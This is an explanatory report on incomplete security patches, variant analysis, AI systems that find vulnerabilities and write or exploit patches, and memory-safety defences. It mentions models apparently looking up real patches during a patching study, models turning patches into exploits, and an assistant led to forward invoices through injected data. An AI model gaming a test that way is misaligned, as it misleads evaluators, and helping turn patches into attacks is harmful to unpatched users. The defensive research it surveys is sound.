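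The failed patches were small, adding an average of about 33 lines in two or three files. Liu and colleagues did not compare them with patches that worked, so this does not show that small patches are riskier. Li and Paxson found that security fixes in general tend to be smaller and more localised than other bug fixes.

Most of the Linux failures took between 50 and 200 days to come to light. Qi and colleagues report much shorter delays. Of the 518 incomplete fixes for which they give an interval, 336 (65%) had their last patch within a day of the first, and only 37 (7%) took more than 30 days. Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. A developer who notices a mistake the same day will often add another patch to the same record. A failure discovered months later is more likely to get its own CVE number, and the 26 Linux cases cover 52 numbers.

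Liu and colleagues also see a decline in incomplete fixes since 2010, which they attribute to more careful patching. They may be right, but recent failures had also had less time to be discovered when the study ended in August 2022. The researchers found one incomplete fix that developers had later corrected through an ordinary bug fix, without recording it as a vulnerability.

### Speed, staffing and incentives

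More skilled developers would not necessarily solve the problem. Qi and colleagues found that when a first patch introduced a new vulnerability, the patch's author was almost always highly experienced, and often a founder or core developer of the project. Senior developers may write most of the security patches, so this finding doesn't show that experience makes mistakes more likely. But it suggests that even experienced developers need someone else to check their patches.

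Such checks take time, and Stone, writing as an outsider, suspects that software companies don't give reviewers enough of it or reward them for security work. The Safari history is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much time the reviewers had or what their managers valued. Stone also argues that thorough review would save companies money in the long run, because Apple had to investigate, repair and test the same bug again nine years later, while attackers were using it. A manager who has to ship the next release may still prefer to save the time now, especially since users suffer much of the harm from a later attack.

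Even when developers have a warning, they need time to follow it up, and sometimes they don't look widely enough before attackers find a variant. In August and September 2019, two researchers separately reported flaws in the code that Chrome on Android used to play copy-protected media. In both, the program used memory after freeing it. According to Stone, comments in the bug tracker noted that the code needed a closer look. In April 2020, someone reported that attackers were exploiting essentially the same bug as the September one through another path.

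Stone puts some of the blame on researchers, who often report a bug and then never check how the patch works or explore related attacks. Their reports also tend to describe only one route to the flaw, which Qi and colleagues give as one reason developers start by patching a single location. Stone suggests that companies show a planned patch to the person who reported the bug, who may see a gap before the patch reaches users.

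Patching takes more work when developers support several versions of a program. ImageMagick, an image-editing program, has three versions in active maintenance, and about one in three of its vulnerability fixes needed several patches, compared with about one in 18 for Linux. Adapting a fix to another version can take weeks, and once the fix is published for one version, attackers can study it and look for the same flaw in the others.

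Software makers also have good reasons to release a narrow patch first. A full repair can take months, and a large change is more likely to break something that customers depend on. In one Linux case, a developer added a check on the names of network devices but misread what the checking function returned, so the patched system rejected most valid names. A company that supports millions of machines will want to test a large change thoroughly before releasing it.

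Whether a quick patch is a good idea depends partly on who already knows about the flaw. Suppose developers can release a narrow patch on day 3 and a complete one on day 30, users install patches at once, and attackers need 14 days to study the narrow patch and find a variant. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw on day 0, waiting for the complete patch leaves users exposed for 30 days. Releasing both patches leaves them exposed for 16 days, during the first 3 days and from day 17 to day 30. But if the developers stop after the narrow patch, users are exposed again from day 17 until someone notices.

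The calculation changes if the only person who knows about the flaw is a researcher who reported it privately. Waiting until day 30 might then cause no exposure, while releasing the narrow patch on day 3 would show attackers where to look and give them 13 days to use the variant. The developers would be relying on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. If the software is open source, they would also have to keep the unfinished repair out of public view. Li and Paxson found that attackers who watch public code can often learn of a flaw weeks or months before its disclosure.

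## How do defenders search for variants, and how well does it work?

Variant analysis is the search for other vulnerabilities like one already known. Defenders usually go through these steps:

1. Find the root cause of the reported flaw.
2. Describe it as a pattern that could occur elsewhere.
3. Search for the pattern and check each match.
4. Examine the planned patch for paths it leaves open.
5. Add tests for the original flaw and for each variant.

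Stone recommends that the root cause analysis also cover how the flaw got into the code. If a developer copied the faulty code from another program, for example, defenders need to search that program too.

### The Linux flaw that survived in tmpfs

If a Linux program has a setting called the setgid bit, whoever runs it gets the privileges of the group that owns the file. Linux therefore clears the bit when a user outside that group changes the file's permissions in the usual way. But users can also change permissions by attaching an access control list, which names particular people and what they may do. According to the Linux kernel's *posix_acl*, the message that accompanied the first fix for this flaw (CVE-2016-7097), doing so left the bit in place and so bypassed the check.

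The first fix changed 16 files and fixed the flaw in several file systems. It missed tmpfs, which relied on a function called simple_set_acl in Linux's general code for access lists, separate from the rest of tmpfs. Gu Zheng (2017) corrected that function by adding four lines and removing five. According to NVD's *CVE-2017-5551 Detail*, the tmpfs flaw resulted from the incomplete first fix and let local users gain a group's privileges.

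The root cause was that code changed a file's permissions for a user without clearing the setgid bit when it should have. To search for variants, an analyst has to turn that description into a pattern that can be matched against code. Searching for the exact lines that the first fix replaced in one file system finds direct copies but misses functions that do the same thing with different code. Searching for all code that changes a file's permissions would find simple_set_acl, but also code that creates new files or reads permissions from disk, where no check is needed. A better pattern would combine several conditions, for example by matching functions that store an access list, update the permissions and never reach the code that clears the bit.

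Two fractions describe this trade-off:

precision = real variants among the matches ÷ all matches

recall = real variants among the matches ÷ all real variants

Suppose a program contains ten variants. A narrow pattern gives five matches, four of them real, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. A broad pattern gives 2,000 matches that include all ten variants, so its recall is 100% but its precision is 0.5%. At 15 minutes per match, an analyst would need 500 hours to check them all.

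Analysts can measure a search's precision by checking its matches, but they can't measure its recall on real software because they don't know how many variants are left. Most published results are therefore counts of what a search found, which don't show how many variants it missed.

### Searching with code queries

People used to look for variants with text search and "painstaking manual code audits" (abstract of a talk at SPLASH, a programming conference, 2020). A good auditor can recognise the same mistake in code that looks quite different, but few people have the skill and the work is slow. Query languages such as CodeQL automate part of this work. CodeQL turns a program into a database that an analyst can query for code with certain properties.

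Many queries look for a path from a source to a sink without a check in between. A source is where outside data enters the program, and a sink is an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input. In a path traversal flaw, the source might be a file name in a web request, the sink might be a function that opens files, and the missing check might be a test that the file is in a permitted folder. A presentation at the security conference HITCON describes two old flaws this way, with the classes that receive web requests as sources and a function that sends out a file as the sink. The resulting query found a new flaw in ClientDependency, a component for websites.

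Small details of a query affect how many false alarms it raises. For example, several libraries may have functions with the same name, so GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) recommends restricting a query to the relevant library.

MSRC's *Vulnerability hunting with Semmle QL part 1* (2018) describes how Microsoft's security response team used an earlier version of CodeQL. After finding the root cause of a flaw, the team wrote a query to find similar code, checked the matches and passed the real flaws to the engineers. The team then saved the query so that they and other teams could rerun it later and on other programs.

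One of the team's queries looked for a faulty check on addition. In a 16-bit variable, the sum of 60,000 and 10,000 wraps round to 4,464. Programmers often detect this by testing whether the sum is smaller than one of the numbers they added. But on ordinary computers, C and C++ do such additions in at least 32 bits, so the program gets 70,000. That is larger than 60,000, so the check passes. If the program then stores the sum in 16 bits, it still wraps round to 4,464.

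The query matched comparisons between a sum and one of its parts where the parts were smaller than 32 bits. It excluded cases where the programmer had first explicitly converted the sum back to the smaller size, because the check works in those cases. It found no variants in Chakra, the Microsoft Edge browser engine that had contained the original flaw, but it found several in other parts of Windows.

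Another query looked for places where Edge saved the location of an array in memory, called a function that might run a web page's script, and then used the array. The script could free the array's memory before Edge used it. The query identified the risky functions by following calls from one function to the next, rather than from a list of names. It found four variants besides the reported flaw, and Microsoft rated all of them critical.

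The JScript flaws also came from scripts that ran in the middle of an operation. Microsoft published this method in August 2018, four months before the first of those flaws became known, but still patched JScript one path at a time. A method for finding variants doesn't help if nobody applies it to the program in question, or if the queries don't fit the bug.

Outside researchers have had similar successes. CyberArk's *Make Memcpy Safe Again* reports that one query for suspicious memory copies found seven new vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video program. But people rarely write articles about queries that find nothing, so we can't tell from these examples how often a query is worth the effort.

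### Searching through past fixes

Analysts can also start from the fix instead of the flaw. Liu and colleagues assumed that developers who made the same change in many similar modules might have forgotten one. They collected the fixes for 1,615 Linux vulnerabilities and split them into 2,753 patches of one file each. The tool FixMiner compared the structure of the changes to recognise the same kind of edit in different code, and found 311 patterns. When one fix repeated a pattern across many files, the researchers checked by hand whether developers had missed a similar module.

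They found two incomplete fixes that nobody had recorded as incomplete. Linux developers had already corrected one, in television drivers that failed to limit the length of a message properly. The other, still uncorrected, involved a memory flaw that developers had fixed in 2017 in the code for 12 processor types, including those in most PCs and phones. When Linux added support for another type, NDS32, the following year, the NDS32 developers reused old code without the fix.

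The NDS32 variant did not exist when the developers wrote the original patch, so even a perfect search then would have missed it. Stored queries help because developers can run them on new code as it arrives.

The low yield of two finds in 1,615 vulnerabilities doesn't show that nearly all the other fixes were complete. The method only works when a fix repeats the same edit in several places, and it looks for only one of the three causes that Liu and colleagues identified. They don't say how many candidates they rejected, or whether the search would have caught the tmpfs mistake and the other cases they already knew about. They also cite an earlier study of Eclipse and Mozilla, in which 14–15% of later patches differed substantially from the first patch in both location and connections to other code. Searching for similar edits would probably miss many of those.

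### Adjusting a fuzzer

A fuzzer can find flaws that nobody has described as a pattern, because it only has to find an input that crashes the program. When someone reports a flaw that a fuzzer should have caught, Stone advises finding out why it didn't and changing the fuzzer, which may then find variants too.

Google Project Zero (2024) reports that an AI system found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, although fuzzers had been testing the program for years. The flaw was in an extension that generates series of numbers. One fuzzing setup did not include the extension. Another used an older version of the affected function, which did not have the flaw. A third was set up correctly, but hardly anyone seemed to use it.

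The team tried that third setup and did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. Adding the relevant database keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary did not help enough either. Fuzzers often keep inputs that reach new parts of a program and build further inputs from them, but this flaw depended on a particular combination of ordinary-looking words, so reaching new code was a poor guide to finding it. The team concluded that the fuzzer would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an example very close to the one that caused the crash. But their fuzzer is not well suited to database queries, and they thought one designed for SQLite would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as their AI system.

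### Giving the search to a language model

The AI system was Big Sleep, which Project Zero developed with Google DeepMind. The team chose variant analysis over an open-ended search for vulnerabilities because a past fix gives a language model a concrete starting point.

The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite and removed trivial ones. For each remaining change, they gave the model the developers' description and the changed lines, and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. The model could read other parts of the program and run tests in a debugger.

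It found one exploitable flaw. SQLite normally numbers columns from zero, but it uses −1 to mean a row's built-in identifier. The function that generates series did not handle −1 correctly, so it could write to memory before the start of a list. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

The flaw was only loosely related to the change the model had started from, so it was not a variant in the strict sense. The model triggered it while trying to test for a different suspected bug, which the team says often happens to human researchers too. The team doesn't report how many changes the model examined or how many false leads it produced, so this one find isn't enough to estimate a yield.

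The numbers were much larger in 2026. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) cites an Axios headline that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had uncovered 500 "zero-day" flaws in open-source software. Here "zero-day" means previously unknown, not exploited by attackers. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) notes that flaws had gone undetected for decades. According to *Firefox*, a notice on the news site LWN, version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found. Firefox's developers said they had found no kind of vulnerability that people could discover but the model could not.

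DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a skeptical assessment that Mythos might be a little better than earlier tools, but not enough to make a significant difference to code analysis. It adds that using such tools is still essential.

These totals don't measure how many of the flaws were variants. A former vulnerability researcher quoted on Willison's blog argues that the work suits language models because it is "pattern-driven" and there are many public examples to learn from. If so, a large share of the flaws may resemble earlier bugs, but checking this would require comparing each flaw with older ones.

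Large audits also leave developers with more to check and repair. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Two sandbox escapes one coalition and 622 patches* reports that one monthly Microsoft release covered a record 622 vulnerabilities. A team with hundreds of reports to handle may have less time to look for variants of each vulnerability, unless it can automate that search too.

### Checking the patch and keeping a test

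An analyst reviewing a planned patch can ask whether it covers every path to the root cause, whether it relies on an assumption an attacker can break, and whether it adds a new flaw. The analyst should also try to defeat the patch, as Stone did with splwow64.

*Patch Wednesday* (Dahan, 2025) describes an AI system that automates part of this for Windows updates. The system finds the changed files, compares the old and new versions, separates security fixes from routine changes and explains the root cause. It also looks for a way around the patch. In a manual check of selected reports, the system had identified the right file 88.6% of the time, the right function 83.9% and the right root cause 71.4%. Dahan doesn't report how often the system correctly judges whether a patch is complete, which would matter most here.

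The system did badly when an update changed too much. In one case, Microsoft had modified 3,791 functions in the same file, and the system analysed the wrong one, though it reported only 20% confidence in that result.

Once the patch is ready, developers should turn the original flaw and each variant into regression tests, and run those tests beyond the code they changed. Gu Zheng pointed out that a test in the standard collection for Linux file systems exposes the tmpfs flaw. The test creates a file with the setgid bit, has a user outside the file's group change its access list, and checks that the bit has been cleared. Running it on every file system that supports access lists would have caught this variant without any new pattern or query.

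### Patches written by language models

Language models can also write the patches, but tests in 2026 suggest that many of these would be incomplete. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a study of six recent vulnerabilities whose full repair required changes in several places. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, made 6,480 attempts. The researchers excluded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked up the real patch, and sorted the remaining 6,080:

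| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and did no other harm | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some of the instructions contained deliberate mistakes about the cause or the right repair. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the instructions contained only correct information and fell to 15% when they contained incorrect information. These results are consistent with Stone's advice to start with the root cause.

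More than a third of the patches that worked were fragile, because they blocked a path to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. One of the six vulnerabilities was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, which passed user input to a component that could run commands. The models often neutralised certain characters in the input, but an attacker may find another input that avoids those characters. The proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one. 1Password reports on *Off-by-1 Labs* that 17% of all patches fixed the vulnerability robustly.

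Press reports defined success differently. The eSecurity Planet headline *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* matches the 53.9% figure. CyberScoop reported a 47% success rate for fully fixing a vulnerability without introducing new problems. The nearest figure in the original is 46.1%, the sum of the first two rows, but the patches in the second row did introduce problems, such as rejecting valid input.

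The original figures have weaknesses too. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, the full paper reports that the automated grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The graders were the same two models that wrote the patches. For a Linux flaw, the graders compared patches with the maintainers' first fix, which contained a mistake. The critique says that 248 of 783 patches repeated the mistake and that the graders caught only 24 of those 248.

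If these details are right, the 26.0% includes some patches that should have failed, although grading errors on the other vulnerabilities could have failed patches that should have passed. The critique's accusation of deliberate deception goes well beyond this evidence. A fairer complaint is that the study doesn't compare the models with human developers, whose first attempt at the Linux fix was also wrong. 1Password says critics also suggested that the limits it placed on the models may have hurt their performance.

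*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) reports a similar figure from an easier test of completeness. A Google model (the paper calls it Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3.0 Flash in another) wrote 319 patches for 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs. A patch counted as correct if the patched program compiled and passed both the available exploit tests and its ordinary tests. By this standard, 79 patches (24.8%) were correct. Another 33 (10.3%) passed the ordinary tests but left the program exploitable, so a team without a security test might have released them.

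The two success rates are similar but measure different things. 1Password required a patch to close every known exploit path. Under Al-Maamari's criterion, a patch could pass by blocking the tested path while leaving another open, so the share of complete patches could be lower than 24.8%. But the model worked from a short instruction and couldn't run the code and correct its mistakes. Developers who use a newer model with testing tools might get better results.

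A test can also be too strict. CVE-Bench's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* tried five models on 20 vulnerabilities and later found that five of the security tests rejected valid repairs. Correcting them raised each model's success rate by three to seven percentage points.

### Attackers can study patches too

Attackers can carry out almost every step of variant analysis themselves, starting from a published patch. Dahan says attackers and defenders can both use his system. The Big Sleep team considers manual variant analysis cost-effective for attackers.

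*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn patches into attacks on machines that had not yet installed them. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight of 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the first within an hour. It also produced exploits for eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. The Firefox exploits ran against the engine alone, not the whole browser, and a real attack involves further steps. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable.

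These attacks used the original flaws, not variants. But the model had to work out what each patch had fixed, which is also how an attacker would start looking for a variant. If this step now takes hours, releasing a narrow patch first becomes less attractive. In the earlier hypothetical example with patches on days 3 and 30, cutting the attackers' time from 14 days to one would raise users' exposure from 16 days to 29, compared with 30 days if only the complete patch were released.

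Attackers also need only one variant that works, while defenders have to find them all. But defenders can begin before the patch is public, they have the original report, and the developers of closed-source software can search code that attackers see only in compiled form. These advantages help only if the developers search before they release the patch.

### Does variant analysis prevent attacks?

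No study appears to measure whether variant analysis reduces later exploitation. Stone wrote that better patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in her mid-2022 count. That is an expert's judgement made after the attacks, when both the earlier bugs and their variants were known. It doesn't show that a search before the attacks would have found the variants, or that the attackers wouldn't have switched to unrelated flaws.

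A direct experiment would need a great many patches because exploited variants are rare. Suppose attackers exploit a variant after 17 in every 10,000 patches, the invented rate used earlier, and variant analysis halves this. A trial would need roughly 28,000 patches with the analysis and 28,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing companies that search for variants with those that don't would be unreliable, because the ones that search may also have better developers or be more attractive targets.

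Researchers would have more cases if they counted all variants reported after a patch instead of only the exploited ones. But a team that searches harder will report more variants, which could make its record look worse. A fair comparison would have to apply the same search to both groups of patches some time later.

Individual finds give some reason to think the searches help. Microsoft's query for Edge led to four critical flaws that its engineers could fix, and the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found never reached an official release. Nobody knows whether attackers would have found any of these. A July 2025 case may be stronger evidence. AI Era's *Big Sleep (Google Project Zero + DeepMind)*, a third-party timeline, lists another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, that was reportedly known only to attackers when Big Sleep found it. If that is accurate, the find probably hindered an attack, although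 the timeline doesn't establish that Big Sleep found the flaw by looking for a variant of an earlier bug.

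## When does a repair remove a whole class of bugs?

A repair removes a whole class of bugs when it enforces a rule that any bug in the class would have to break, wherever it occurs in the program. Engineers have built such repairs for a few classes. These repairs work well on the code they cover, but a lot of code remains uncovered.

The earlier example of the 20-byte name field shows how this differs from other repairs:

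| Level of repair | In the example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| One path | The sign-up page rejects long names | The settings page, which uses the same routine |
| One bug with its variants | The copying routine checks the length, whichever page calls it | Other routines with length mistakes of their own |
| A bug class | Developers rewrite the program in a language that checks every copy | Flaws of other types |
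| Limits on damage | The program runs in a sandbox that can't read other users' files | The bug, and anything the sandbox still allows |

A complete patch, in Stone's sense, fixes one bug and its variants. It does not prevent developers from making the same kind of mistake in new code.

### Chrome and freed memory

About half of Chrome's known exploitable bugs were use-after-free bugs when Google (2022) announced MiraclePtr, a defence against them. In these bugs, as in the JScript flaws, the program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it. They are hard to avoid because usually no single programmer has made an obvious mistake. One programmer reasonably assumes that some data will last for a certain time, and a later change makes that assumption false, much as in the Safari case.

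MiraclePtr counts pointers so that the allocator, which hands out memory, doesn't reuse a piece while a protected pointer still refers to it:

1. The allocator keeps a hidden counter for each piece of memory.
2. A protected pointer adds one when it starts referring to the memory and subtracts one when it stops.
3. If the program frees the memory while the counter is above zero, the allocator quarantines it and overwrites the contents with a special pattern.
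4. The allocator reuses the memory only when the counter reaches zero.

The program still contains the bug, but an attacker can no longer fill the freed memory with their own data, as attackers did in Internet Explorer. The program usually crashes instead. Google's *MiraclePtr One Pager* (2021) describes the goal as turning these security bugs into ordinary crashes or memory leaks.

Other designs relied on chance, unlike the counter, which gives attackers nothing to guess. These designs gave each piece of memory a tag, and a pointer worked only if its own tag matched. A 16-bit tag has 65,536 possible values, so an outdated pointer would rarely match by accident. But glazunov (2020) warned in *BackupRefPtr*, the counter's design document, that attackers could use known processor weaknesses to search for a match. Among about 300 randomly tagged objects, there is an even chance that two share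 a tag.

However, MiraclePtr protects only the pointers that engineers have converted. They had converted more than 15,000 by the launch, but left out temporary variables and some others because the extra counting would have slowed the browser. At first, MiraclePtr also ran only in Chrome's central browser process, not in the separate, sandboxed renderer processes that run web pages.

In a later update, Google (2024) reviewed the 168 use-after-free bugs reported since MiraclePtr's launch, excluding those in sandboxed renderers. MiraclePtr had made 57% of them, or about 96, unexploitable, but did not stop the other 72 or so. Google had meanwhile extended it to pointers that the program stores for a later function call, which covered 39 more bugs. If all 39 are among the 168, the share would have been about a third without that extension. MiraclePtr increased the browser process's memory use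 by 5.5–8% on desktop computers.

The crashes also help Google find bugs. In 2023, engineers found five of the six critical vulnerabilities in Chrome's standard version while investigating MiraclePtr crash reports. They had fixed another such bug in 2022, and months later Google caught attackers using it against a different browser that shared Chrome's code but didn't yet have the fix. The attackers may have learned of the bug from the fix.

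### Did MiraclePtr stop attacks on Chrome?

Stone and colleagues report that none of the eight Chrome zero-days of 2023 was a use-after-free, for the first time since anyone began detecting zero-days in Chrome. They credit Chrome's defences, including MiraclePtr. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. If each of the eight had had a 50% chance of being a use-after-free, the probability of none would be 1 in 256, and with a 25% chance it would be about 1 in 10.

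But MiraclePtr can't be the whole explanation. In January 2024, Google was still only planning to enable it in the renderer, where an attack from a malicious web page usually begins. Yet bugs in the DOM, the renderer's model of the page, also disappeared from the Chrome zero-days of 2023. Safari does not use MiraclePtr, and only one of its 11 zero-days that year was in the DOM. Historically, about 60% of browser attacks that ran the attacker's code targeted JavaScript engines and 40% targeted the DOM. In 2023, the split across both browsers was nine to one. Attackers seem to have turned away from the DOM in both browsers, which suggests a shared cause.

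Use-after-free bugs have since returned. International Business Times Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) covers the year to early November, and at least three of the eight were of this type:

- **February:** a flaw in the code that controls how pages look. According to The Hacker News' *New Chrome Zero-Day (CVE-2026-2441) Under Active Attack* (2026), it let attackers run code inside the sandbox.
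- **April:** a flaw in Chrome's graphics code. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2026) describes it as usable by an attacker who had already taken over the renderer.
- **November:** a flaw in the code that reads XML, a common data format. In Infobae's *Google corrigió una falla de Chrome que ya usaban atacantes* (2026), a researcher credited with reporting it says the faulty code belongs to a library written 27 years ago. International Business Times Australia credits him with a second XML flaw that Google fixed the same day.

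Google was withholding the technical details of the November flaw, so outsiders couldn't tell whether MiraclePtr should have covered it. The number of Chrome zero-days hasn't fallen much. There were eight in 2023, and the press counts eight for 2025 and eight for 2026 by early November.

The 57% figure is better evidence that MiraclePtr works than the clean record of 2023. It measures the share of known bugs the defence stops, so it doesn't depend on which bugs attackers choose or whether anyone detects their attacks.

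### Languages that check memory use

C and C++, the languages behind most browsers and operating systems, leave it to programmers to check lengths and to stop using memory they have freed. A memory-safe language enforces both. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects a program in which a reference could outlast its data. A Rust program that tries to write 30 bytes into a 20-byte array stops before it overwrites anything else.

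The Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019, mostly without rewriting old code. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024), and to below 20% in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Google says the number of memory errors also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the smaller share isn't only due to other bugs becoming more common.

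It may seem odd that this worked while most of Android's code was still unsafe. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that developers gradually find and fix those in old code. If the lifetimes of vulnerabilities follow an exponential distribution with an average of L years, the share still present after t years is

e^(−t/L)

With L = 2.5, the value in Google's simulation, 13.5% of vulnerabilities remain after five years, about a 7.4-fold reduction. A study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which give a 3.4-fold reduction. These are averages, and a 27-year-old library can still contain a serious flaw.

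Vander Stoep also reports that the team has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code. The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its bugs, but even if nine out of ten were still undiscovered, the density would be 2 per million, or 500 times lower than for C and C++. Developers chose which parts to write in Rust, so this was not a controlled experiment, but that choice is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

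The one near miss was in an image library. Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe" and do things there that the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware directly. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, and one in the image library could write past the end of its memory. The team fixed the bug before release. Android's allocator would also have prevented attackers from exploiting the bug. It surrounds large pieces of memory with areas that the program may not touch, so the overflow caused a crash.

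A language's safety also depends on the software that runs it. Scripts in Internet Explorer had no direct access to memory, but attackers could still use them to exploit memory errors in the script engine.

The compiler checks Rust's rule each time someone builds the program, so the rule also covers code that developers add later, which a single search for variants does not.

### Keeping data apart from commands

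Many websites store their data in databases that accept commands written in a language called SQL. In the simplest design, the website builds each command by pasting a visitor's text into a sentence such as "find the customer whose name is '…'". The name O'Brien breaks this command, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and parses "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can use the same flaw to run their own commands, which is called SQL injection.

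Blocking apostrophes would reject names like O'Brien, and attackers may find other inputs that have the same effect. A parameterised query removes the underlying confusion between data and commands. The website sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database takes the command's structure from the version with the placeholder, so it can only treat what the visitor typed as a name to look for. Prompt injection also relies on confusing data with commands, but whether a language model can keep the two apart is a separate question.

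Parameterised queries have existed for decades, yet Charrier and colleagues found that SQL injection flaws were common among the 2025 zero-days in business equipment connected to the web. The repair works only where developers use it, and most programming languages still let them paste text into a command. Placeholders also can't hold some parts of a command, usually including the name of the table to search, so some programs still have to build those parts from text.

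Developers are more likely to follow the rule if their tools reject code that breaks it. Google calls this approach Safe Coding and says it has worked against cross-site scripting, in which a website shows one visitor's text to another and the browser runs that text as a program.

### Where did the attackers go?

Browsers made up less than 10% of the zero-days that Google counted in 2025, compared with about 20% in 2023. Other targets became more common:

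| Target | Zero-days in 2023 | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers | 19 | fewer than 9 |
| Operating systems | 33 | 39 |
| Business products | 36 | 43 |

Charrier and colleagues take the decline in browser attacks as a sign that the defences are working. They add that attackers have become better at hiding, which may have reduced the number detected. Nobody knows how much of the decline each explains.

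In the table, browsers lost at least 11 zero-days and the other two categories gained 13. Some attackers may have moved from browsers to easier targets, but some of the growth in business products probably had nothing to do with browser defences. Business products had already grown from about 12% of zero-days in 2019 to 35% in 2022, the year Chrome first shipped MiraclePtr. The attackers also differ. Companies that sell spyware to governments were behind 24 of the 37 zero-days in browsers and mobile devices in 2023, whereas state espionage groups in 2025 concentrated on security products and equipment at the edge of networks.

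Evidence of displacement is better within single products. In 2019, more than half of the Windows zero-days were in Win32k, a part of Windows that handles graphics and on-screen windows. Microsoft then restricted access to it, and by 2023 attackers were using many different components. Similarly, an attacker who has taken over a Chrome renderer can escape the sandbox through the browser process, which MiraclePtr protects, or through the operating system. All the browser sandbox escapes from 2025 that Charrier and colleagues examined targeted the operating system or the device's hardware.

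A defence is still useful if attackers switch to other kinds of bugs, because they have to do new research and may need more bugs for each attack. For instance, the eight iOS zero-days of 2023 came from only four attack chains.

Memory errors as a whole still accounted for roughly 35% of the 2025 zero-days, or about 30 cases, and use-after-free bugs remained among the main ways into browsers and operating systems. Engineers have known for years how to prevent these errors in new code, but a great deal of old C and C++ is still in use.

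### What a class-level repair needs

These repairs were possible because engineers could define the class exactly and enforce the rule at a point that the code has to pass through:

| Repair | Rule | Enforced by | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiraclePtr | No reuse of memory while a protected pointer refers to it | The allocator | Unconverted pointers |
| Rust | No access to memory that is freed or out of bounds | The compiler and checks while the program runs | Unsafe blocks, code in other languages |
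| Parameterised queries | Visitors' text never becomes part of a command | The database interface | Commands built by pasting text |

Both conditions matter. The rule against pasting text into commands is as exact as the others, but many developers can ignore it, so SQL injection persists. The gaps that remain in each case are also fairly easy to describe, so engineers know where to look for more bugs.

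Many vulnerabilities break no rule that a compiler could check. For example, the faulty permissions code behind the tmpfs flaw handled memory correctly, and a Rust version could have contained the same mistake. Charrier and colleagues note that flaws in a product's logic or design are harder for its maker to detect, because the software is doing what its developers intended.

Chrome's "Infinity" bug is another difficult case. The JavaScript engine made a wrong prediction about a number and generated faulty machine code based on that prediction. Rewriting the engine in Rust would not necessarily have helped, because Rust's compiler doesn't check code that the engine generates later. Nobody has a simple rule that excludes all such mistakes, so Google added a sandbox within the engine that restricts which memory a mistake can affect. Attackers now need both a bug in the engine and a way around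 the sandbox. Apple's Lockdown Mode, which switches off features that attackers often use, also limits what they can do with bugs that defenders haven't found. Stone and colleagues say it would have protected users from most of the iOS attack chains discovered in 2023.

Without such limits, a single bug can expose all the data a program can access. Charrier and colleagues describe attacks on a Samsung service that automatically scans the images on a phone. The service had access to every photo and video on the device and processed images outside any sandbox, so attackers needed only one memory error in its image library to reach all of those files.

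## Does a learned model have root causes, patches and variants?

A learned model has root causes, patches and variants, but in a looser sense than software does. People have traced the causes of a few failures, but a cause may lie in thousands of training examples instead of one faulty line of code. This makes it harder to fix a failure without changing other behavior, and harder to tell whether two failures are related.

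Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, made an early comparison of this kind for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They start from the point that data shapes a model, not a programmer's logic, so there is rarely a small, local error to correct. They list four differences from ordinary vulnerabilities:

- repairs are often partial and expensive
- many systems stay vulnerable because the vendor can't or won't fix them
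- a flaw may exist in only one user's copy of a model
- demonstrations of attacks often don't work outside the laboratory

Lohn and Hoffman wrote before ChatGPT existed and took many of their examples from image recognition. The first two points have held up better than the last two.

### Can anyone find the root cause?

Engineers could find the unchecked copies in splwow64 by reading the code, but reading a model's parameters doesn't explain why an assistant forwarded the invoices.

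The training data is another place to look for a root cause. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that nobody can attribute a model's reasoning mistake to any portion of the data. On this view, bad behaviour comes from large parts of the dataset acting together, and one popular dataset would take a person more than 85,000 years to read. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), attribution is difficult because each training example changes a vast number of parameters very slightly, so its effect is hard to separate from the noise.

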